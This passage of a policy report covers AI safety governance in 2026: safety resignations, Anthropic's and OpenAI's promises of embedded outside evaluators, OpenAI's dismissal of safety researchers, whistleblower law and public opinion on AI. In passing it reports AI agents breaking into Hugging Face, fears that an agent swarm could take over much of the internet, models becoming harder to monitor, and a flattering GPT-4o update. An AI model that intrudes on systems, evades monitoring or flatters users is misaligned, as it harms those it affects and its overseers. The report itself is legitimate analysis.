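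Coxon's sacrifice was limited, because he kept shares in OpenAI and researchers with his experience can easily find new work. He accused OpenAI too, however, so he had little hope of raising the value of those shares. His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead companies to skip steps.

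Some colleagues who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Two earlier safety resignations had attracted much less attention. The view counts in the table come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

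| Who resigned | Views of the post | What followed inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million | OpenAI disbanded the long-term safety team Leike had helped to lead, then created a safety committee |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in two days | No known concession; Anthropic dropped its pause pledge later that month |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 100 million within days | Anthropic promised evaluators permanent access four days later |

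Leike had written that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The new committee was a modest response to this criticism, since Altman was one of its first members. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later.

Leike and Sharma had both led teams, so seniority doesn't explain the difference in reach. Lichtenberg thinks the public was more willing to listen in September 2026, partly because many Americans had turned against data centres that year. He also mentions the "availability cascade", a theory by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread true warnings as well as false ones, so 100 million views are weak evidence of whether Coxon was right, but they did give politicians a reason to respond. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican,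 called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, was working on a bill to pause development.

### Why Amodei and Altman promised more

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI. He meant taking enough time to make each model safe, not halting training. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first of these immediately, without waiting for its rivals. The evaluators would stay permanently and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

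Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Elon Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data-centre capacity, wrote that "Dario is right".

Amodei did not cite Coxon's resignation as a reason for changing his mind, and Coxon had not asked for evaluators, though the timing makes the promise look like a concession. It came four days after the resignation, which was the most widely read in the industry's history. The two reasons Amodei gave were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

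Anthropic had also been moving this way for months. On 4 June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, and about a week before Coxon resigned, it said it would "say more in the coming weeks" about pacing. It had begun letting outside evaluators in even earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for giving it more access to private information than earlier evaluators had received. An outside tester had spent three weeks inside Anthropic before mid-May, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026). METR staff had been working at Anthropic since 12 August, nearly four weeks before Coxon left.

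Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, judged that the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation. Most likely Anthropic was already preparing an announcement, and the resignation led it to publish sooner or promise more. It would be surprising if the resignation had no effect, because Anthropic's own safety researchers were publicly agreeing with Coxon, and senators were discussing new laws while the company prepared to sell shares.

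The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman had told staff about a possible voluntary pause with rival companies. Siddiqui linked this to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the security incidents. Altman was therefore open to slowing down before Amodei wrote. But his promise about evaluators came within hours of Anthropic's and closely resembled it, and the simplest explanation for that is competition.

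In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes how staff can drive that kind of competition. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Turning down a job is a form of exit, and these recruits, unlike staff who leave silently, tell managers why. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies.

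Critics saw a commercial motive in the call for a slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for an end to open-source AI and for concentrating power in Anthropic. A leading AI company would gain if new rules slowed the companies behind it. That potential gain is a reason to examine the rules Anthropic proposes, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would let outsiders inspect its own work first.

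### What evaluators had received by December

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026)). Accenture makes money by helping businesses use AI, so it is a less obviously independent evaluator than a non-profit. On 15 October Anthropic said that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team had six members and Anthropic could not veto its conclusions.

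METR published its first results on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research, which the public could not have learned from outside the company.

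METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible aim for a company that wants AI to advance more slowly. But readers have to trust METR's reasoning instead of checking it. METR was free to say that Anthropic had removed evidence, though it noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the removals.

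Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Amodei wrote in his September essay that Anthropic devotes a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, a claim the check could have helped to test. The project began before he promised permanent access, so later assessments may have better terms.

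OpenAI waited until 16 November to name the four organisations in its first phase of embedded assessments: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). The pilot is temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the measures that control them. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers fix problems, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares to contract work.

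The assessors get access to some of OpenAI's unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, which outsiders rarely see. But only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they discuss anything of substance. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

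These limits could reduce the chance of detection, since employees will probably say less if the company has to know they are speaking.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has also said that standards are lacking. That is a fair reason to start small, but Altman had promised "employee-like access", which would normally include the internal chat system. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Both companies promised in the accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators, which also makes it harder to tell whether staff pressure was the cause.

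The larger promise was to slow down, but by early December the leading companies had not agreed on any limit on the pace of progress. METR's estimate covers the year to October, so it can't show whether Anthropic slowed after Amodei's essay.

### Could one company slow down alone?

One objection to the July statement is that the signatories' employers could have slowed down without anyone's permission. Amodei runs Anthropic and could have ordered it to train less powerful models. Asking the US government for help let executives express alarm without slowing their own companies down.

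They reply that a company that slows down alone only falls behind, which was also Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause pledge. Axios compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. In an invented example, two companies earn $10 billion each if both race, and $12 billion each if both slow down and so avoid expensive accidents. If only one slows down, it earns $4 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. Each company earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each earns $2 billion less than if both had slowed down.

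An agreement could solve this if each company could check that the other was keeping it. The signatories wanted the government to lower C, the cost of caution, by making sure that rivals were cautious too. Some of this probably needs a government, because competition law restricts deals between rivals and no American company can bind a Chinese one.

The reply is much stronger for a long slowdown than for a short one. Both companies stopped some training for weeks that summer without waiting for each other, and Anthropic promised evaluators access before any competitor had agreed to do the same. OpenAI made a similar promise within hours, although in the example a rival would exploit such a step. A company can also move researchers to safety work, give evaluators the internal messages they ask for or publish how it divides its computing power without falling far behind.

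Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. By November Amodei was asking for legislation that would require evaluators inside companies and set speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

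## OpenAI and the terms on which staff may speak, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers in the same week that it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised concerns. The company says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The dismissed researchers say they worked in the way OpenAI expected at the time, and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

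Staff can put pressure on a company only if they can object without losing their jobs or savings. OpenAI has argued with its people about this since May 2024, when it emerged that the company could take back the equity of former employees who criticised it. OpenAI gave up that power within a week. California law now protects some AI workers who report the most serious dangers, but neither that law nor a broader federal proposal would protect someone who warns the press.

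### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity that vests gradually, and employees normally own vested equity for good. But anyone who left OpenAI had 60 days to sign a release, and could lose all their vested equity by refusing. The release contained a non-disparagement clause, which barred them for life from criticising the company, and they were forbidden even to reveal that the clause existed. Someone who signed and later criticised OpenAI could also lose the equity.

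Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign. He risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May, the same day that Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities. Altman wrote the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that contained the provision and his signature. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released nearly all of them from the non-disparagement clause.

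This was a real concession. It came six days after the story broke, it matched what critics wanted, and there is no sign that OpenAI has brought the clause back. It also cost the company no revenue, since OpenAI said it had never used the power. The clause was unusually hard to defend because it threatened almost everyone at OpenAI, including people with no interest in safety. Most employees leave eventually, and few would want their savings to depend on staying silent.

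OpenAI's other agreements drew criticism for longer. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that the company's terms could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal regulators. That month five senators wrote to OpenAI about its employment practices and safety promises, and asked for answers by 13 August (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). On 1 August Chuck Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman to ask what OpenAI had changed so that staff could go to regulators without penalty, the Press Herald (2024) reported. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October, and in May 2025 Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

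By then many of the employees most likely to speak out had left. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left within several months, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI could no longer threaten their equity, but they could not see what happened inside the company after they left.

### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much because those laws deal with illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

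The left-hand column below gives the letter's four requests, as Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* describes them.

| Request | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped such clauses in 2024; Google DeepMind is considering changing its own |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI and Anthropic offer anonymous reporting, but Anthropic's published policy covers only breaches of its safety framework |
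| Support a culture in which current and former staff can criticise openly | Disputed, above all at OpenAI |
| Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No company is known to have agreed |

OpenAI has probably gone furthest in its written policies, but the letter does not account for all of it. The company had dropped its exit clause 12 days before the letter and already had an anonymous hotline, which it mentioned in its reply. The whistleblowing policy came after the letter, but also after the complaint to the financial regulator and the questions from senators.

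The request about confidential information was the most ambitious. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process if an adequate one existed, and should not release secrets unnecessarily. OpenAI answered that it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors, including rival countries. That is a good reason to keep some things secret, such as how someone might steal a model's weights, but a much weaker reason to hide that a company skipped a test. A workable rule would have to distinguish between these kinds of information, and the companies have left that judgment to themselves.

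### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed three people, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She had also coined the term "pacing", which staff adopted in their July statement.

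OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but gave no details. OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required "a high degree of trust".

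A more specific account came out later that month. OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, also reports that the researchers deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

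The three had set out their own version on 8 October, in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, defended what each of them had done. The letter does not give OpenAI's reasons for dismissing Korbak and Wang, but the two described them in separate posts on X, which Forlini quotes. Their situations differed:

- Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In the letter, the three added that the investigation had no precedent, that the company was writing its policies as it went along, and that he had tried to follow them as they then stood.
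- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice dangerous plans. He said that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that he checked in with his managers, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang wrote on X that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her the access for recruiting, she said, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department had not done so. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

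They also denied leaking details of OpenAI's less monitorable models to The Information, which had published an article on the subject on 1 September. They said the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to limit such models. Balesni went further than the joint letter, writing on X that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Outsiders cannot check either account. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in secrecy, since people who investigate a break-in learn how to repeat it. Self-deleting messages also prevent an employer from confirming what someone shared, although many people use them for ordinary privacy. The researchers have given details that OpenAI could contradict. It has not done so publicly, perhaps out of legal caution or because it has no good answers. Both sides could also be partly right. The three might have broken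 a written rule that nobody had enforced before, in which case the important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed people who broke the same rule but had not raised safety concerns.

A similar dispute had arisen in April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who also worked on safety, over a document he had shared with outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said such discussions were normal at the company and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this. He was also one of the few employees who had not signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. Two such disputes in less than three years suggest, at least, that OpenAI had not made its rules on talking to outside experts clear enough.

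Even justified dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking, because colleagues react to what they think happened. Suppose ten employees know their company skipped a safety test, and each has a 5% chance of telling someone outside. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks is 40%. If a few abrupt dismissals reduce each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to 18%. In the invented example from the cost model, the company adopted a safety measure only when the chance of detection was above 24%, so this drop would be enough to make it skip the measure.

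### What followed at OpenAI and in Congress

In their letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked OpenAI to keep its promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They did not ask for their jobs back. They feared the company would use the dismissals as a reason to stop working with METR or reduce evaluators' access. OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

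The worst of these fears did not come true, since METR was among the four groups that OpenAI named in November for its first embedded assessments. But the access was narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI did make one rule clearer, but it did so by limiting what unapproved employees can discuss with Apollo Research. The three had wanted staff to know the limits, but they had also wanted conversations with outsiders to remain easy.

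Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. OpenAI later said the pause had already ended on 1 October. The Democrats wanted answers by 13 November but could not compel Altman to reply, because their party was in the minority in the House.

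In Casar's letter, the lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. In late October, OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident. Catching an incident is easier with a monitor built afterwards than it is live, but the result suggests that the two employees had a point. They had raised their concern internally, as companies tell worried staff to do, and outsiders learned of it only after the break-in.

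*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concluded that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and told the police. But it is true of incidents with no outside victim, where the public depends on people like the three OpenAI dismissed.

### The executive who opposed sexual content in ChatGPT

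OpenAI had dismissed another critic in early January 2026. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reported that Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and had raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She called the allegation "absolutely false", KFGO reported.

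The dismissal came within weeks of her objections, which is consistent with retaliation but doesn't prove it. An employer has to act on a credible complaint of discrimination, even if the accused person has criticised a product. Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to tell whether the complaint was credible. Other employees can't tell either, and a cautious one might decide to keep quiet. Sayidali and colleagues argue that the near impossibility of proving retaliation in such cases is itself a warning to everyone still at the company.

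### What the law protects

No single federal law protects all whistleblowers in private companies. Existing protections mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal acts. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written for frontier developers. Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection. In June 2026 he and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the proposal a better chance of reaching a vote.

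| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | AI company employees and, in the June 2026 version, contractors |
| Which warnings | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53 itself | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of federal law |
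| Who may receive them | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority over the matter | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers |
| Remedy | A court order against the retaliation, and legal fees for an employee who wins | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The federal bill sets a lower bar, and Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades. They are not neutral, since one of them, Koch, founded AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowing policies, but the difference between the two standards is clear from their wording. An employee who expected an AI agent to break into one company's servers might meet the federal standard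 but not California's.

SB 53 and the federal bill would have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to warn the public. SB 53 bars companies from using contracts to stop covered staff from reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities, and the federal bill would protect reports to the government. Neither covers statements made in an interview or an open letter.

Whether the laws would protect Korbak, Wang and Balesni depends on why OpenAI dismissed them. If the reason was Korbak's conversations with METR or the messages to Greenblatt, both laws would probably help little, because METR and Redwood Research are private organisations. If the real reason was a warning the three had given managers about monitoring, they would be in a stronger position. Assessing such risks was part of their work, so SB 53 probably covered them, but they would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the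 danger was catastrophic as the law defines it. The two employees who gave warnings before the Hugging Face break-in would face the same difficulty if OpenAI punished them.

SB 53 fits Beiermeister's case worst. Sexual conversations with a chatbot could seriously harm children without approaching the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and it is unclear whether she is among the employees it covers. The federal bill might have covered her concerns about child exploitation, either as a danger to public safety or because some of that conduct is illegal.

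All of them would also have to deal with OpenAI's stated reasons. SB 53 makes this easier, because an employee has to show only that a protected warning contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. OpenAI would have to say which "clear policies" it meant, and probably whether it had enforced them against anyone else. The public might still not hear the answer if the employee had agreed to private arbitration when taking the job. The federal bill would stop companies from enforcing such agreements in whistleblower cases.

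## What the public says about AI and how it reaches the companies

Employees who warn the public about AI rely on it to act. Most Americans say they want AI companies to be more careful, and 80% told Gallup in 2025 that they wanted safety rules even if development slowed. But only about a fifth put AI among the five issues that most need the government's attention, and many who distrust AI companies use their products anyway. Opposition to data centres, where companies train and run their models, has had much more effect, mainly because residents can press a local council to refuse permission to build them.

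### What people tell pollsters

Gallup ran its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, from 25 April to 5 May 2025. It asked people whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or put speed first even if that meant fewer rules. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure. Support for the rules was nearly as high among Republicans and independents (79% each) as among Democrats (88%).

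Gallup's question is better than most because it mentioned a drawback. But "more slowly" is vague, and people who accept it in a survey might still object to a higher price or a less helpful chatbot. "Maintain" implies that the rules already existed, when the United States had few. The question also combined safety with data security, which worries many people for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind, and 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

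Polls from 2026 had similar results. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported a large survey by the Pew Research Center. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) described a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with a research institute. YouGov (2026) and *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) covered regulation.

| Source | Sample | Question | Answers |
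|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 adults, 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | About two-thirds too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| YouGov | 1,099 adult citizens, 31 March–2 April | Should AI be more or less regulated? | 48% much more, 27% somewhat more |
| Balara | Registered voters, May | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very |
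| Labow | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |

Opinion about the pace of AI was much the same in September as in February, even though in the months between, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and more than 1,100 AI employees asked for a way to slow down. Different organisations ran the two polls, so comparing them could miss a small change.

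Few people have much confidence in the companies, and that has been steady too. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked how much confidence people had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 8% said a great deal or quite a bit, 25% said some, and 59% said not too much or none, the same share as in August 2024. The flattering GPT-4o update and the Grok images both came between the two surveys, and neither seems to have changed that share.

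People trust the government even less. In the February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI effectively. Yet in a March Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said the government was doing too little, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Many people therefore want more rules from a government they expect to handle them badly. This may be why independent testing is popular. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted the companies to do it themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made promises to outside evaluators that are close to what most people wanted, though the companies set the terms.

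Polls by campaign groups need more careful reading. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The institute campaigns for such limits, and it is easy to support waiting for proof of safety when the question doesn't mention the downsides of waiting.

Outside the United States, opinion varies widely. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although worry was high in Western countries. Polling in Britain found that 89% wanted an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, and only 15% thought there was already enough regulation. Public opinion abroad matters to American companies mostly when governments there act, as several did over Grok.

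### Why agreement has little force

Much of this large majority consists of AI companies' own customers, so it may worry the companies less than its size suggests. In February 2026 YouGov found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 58% trusted it little or not at all. Those figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of Americans had used AI and had little or no trust in it. Pew found that about half of adults use chatbots and 59% lack confidence in AI companies, so at least 9% do both. If chatbot use were unrelated to confidence in the companies, the overlap would be about 30%.

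Adults under 30 use AI more than older people do, but they are also more likely to expect it to harm society and themselves. The share of Americans using ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, while confidence in AI companies stayed low. Most users who distrust these companies could easily leave, but each would lose a useful tool, one departure would make no difference to the company, and they probably don't trust its rivals either.

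People's opinions about AI are tied no more closely to their votes than to their purchases. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. AI's share rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. That put AI level with crime and taxes, but behind inflation (61%), jobs (44%) and healthcare (41%). In the same survey, 66% wanted more regulation of AI, so at least two-thirds of that group did not pick AI as one of their five issues.

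Politicians can ignore a majority that wants AI safety rules if few of its members would change their vote over the issue. Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 80,000 want safety rules and 9,000 want faster development. If only 2% of the first group would change their vote over AI, that is 1,600 votes. If 20% of the second group would, perhaps because they work in the industry, that is 1,800. A politician who wants to be re-elected would side with the 9,000, even before counting donations.

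Voters who do care about AI also have trouble deciding which party to reward. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% thought neither party would do a good job. This resembles the market Hirschman described in which every supplier is equally unsatisfactory. An angry voter can switch parties but has little reason to expect a different policy.

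### How residents stopped data centres

Opinion about data centres changed much faster than opinion about AI. In March 2025, 65% of voters supported building them across the United States and 14% opposed it, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*. By December, 45% supported it and 42% opposed it, and by April 2026, 36% supported it and 53% opposed it. Lichtenberg reports that three pollsters and trackers put the turning point in February and March. People are even less willing to have a data centre nearby. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* found that 63% opposed one in or near their community, up 21 points since Emerson last asked.

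Residents could act on this opinion because a developer usually needs a town or county to rezone the land, and often wants a tax break too. Residents can fill the council meeting and, in some places, force a referendum. In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, describes how residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the November ballot, where about 80% voted to overturn it. By then the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed.

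Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by the research group Data Center Watch that Lichtenberg cites. That total overstates the industry's loss, because it includes projects that were only delayed, and a company may be able to build in another county instead. But if the opposition cost developers just 1% of that value, they would have lost $1.3 billion in one quarter. The QuitGPT boycott would have cost OpenAI less than half of that in a year, even on the most generous assumptions.

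State politicians noticed. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had welcomed the industry, but that summer both moved to pause or restrict data centres.

### Why a model is harder to stop than a building

A data centre usually cannot go ahead unless the local council approves it, but a company can release a model without permission from a town or from Congress. Opponents of a data centre therefore need to win only one local decision, and delay helps them. Supporters of a federal safety law have to get it through both chambers and past the president, and any delay leaves companies free to release models in the meantime.

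The people affected by a data centre are also easier to organise, because they live close together and know which building they object to. The dangers in safety frameworks are spread over everyone, and most people have never seen an example. In a March 2026 experiment, the research group Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different kinds of harm from AI. Environmental damage scored highest on the group's index of willingness to act, at 100, followed by job losses at 58, with human extinction lowest at 14. People can believe that extinction would be far worse and still not know what they could do about it.

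Results from the November ballots suggest another difficulty, which is that voters support general procedures less than measures about something specific. Voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. That side averaged 81% where the ballot asked whether people wanted data centres in their area, but 51% where it proposed only a general procedure and didn't mention data centres. Its only loss was over a rule in Harwood, North Dakota, requiring an independent review and a public hearing before the town approved large industrial projects. AI safety laws consist largely of similar procedures, such as publishing a framework and reporting serious incidents, which are hard for voters to picture.

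Opposition to data centres costs AI companies money but gives them no reason to change how they test their models. Towns that refuse permits don't consider that testing, so a careful developer loses as much as a careless one. If refusals cause a shortage of computing power, they might even discourage testing, since tests use computing power that the company could otherwise sell.

Fewer data centres could slow AI development as a whole, which some safety campaigners would welcome. But companies can build elsewhere, including abroad, and a general shortage would affect the most cautious developers as well.

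Complaints about data centres are mostly about something other than AI. In a TrueDot survey of 1,952 registered voters, paid for by OpenAI, 23% said their main worry about data centres was higher electricity bills and 15% said it was harm from AI. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that views about local quality of life influenced support more than any other single factor. Change Research tested the importance of AI more directly by describing data centres to some voters without mentioning it. Opposition was 51% among those voters and 55% among those who read a description that mentioned AI, so most opponents would object to data centres whatever they were used for.

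A company that listens to these voters will offer to pay for its own power, as Microsoft did in January 2026 when it promised to cover its data centres' electricity costs so that neighbours' bills would not rise. That addresses the complaint but doesn't affect how a company tests its models. The anger is about more than electricity bills, though, since 28% in the TrueDot survey said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote. People who feel that nobody consulted them about a data centre may feel the same about AI, and a politician could connect the two.

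### The 99–1 vote and the state laws

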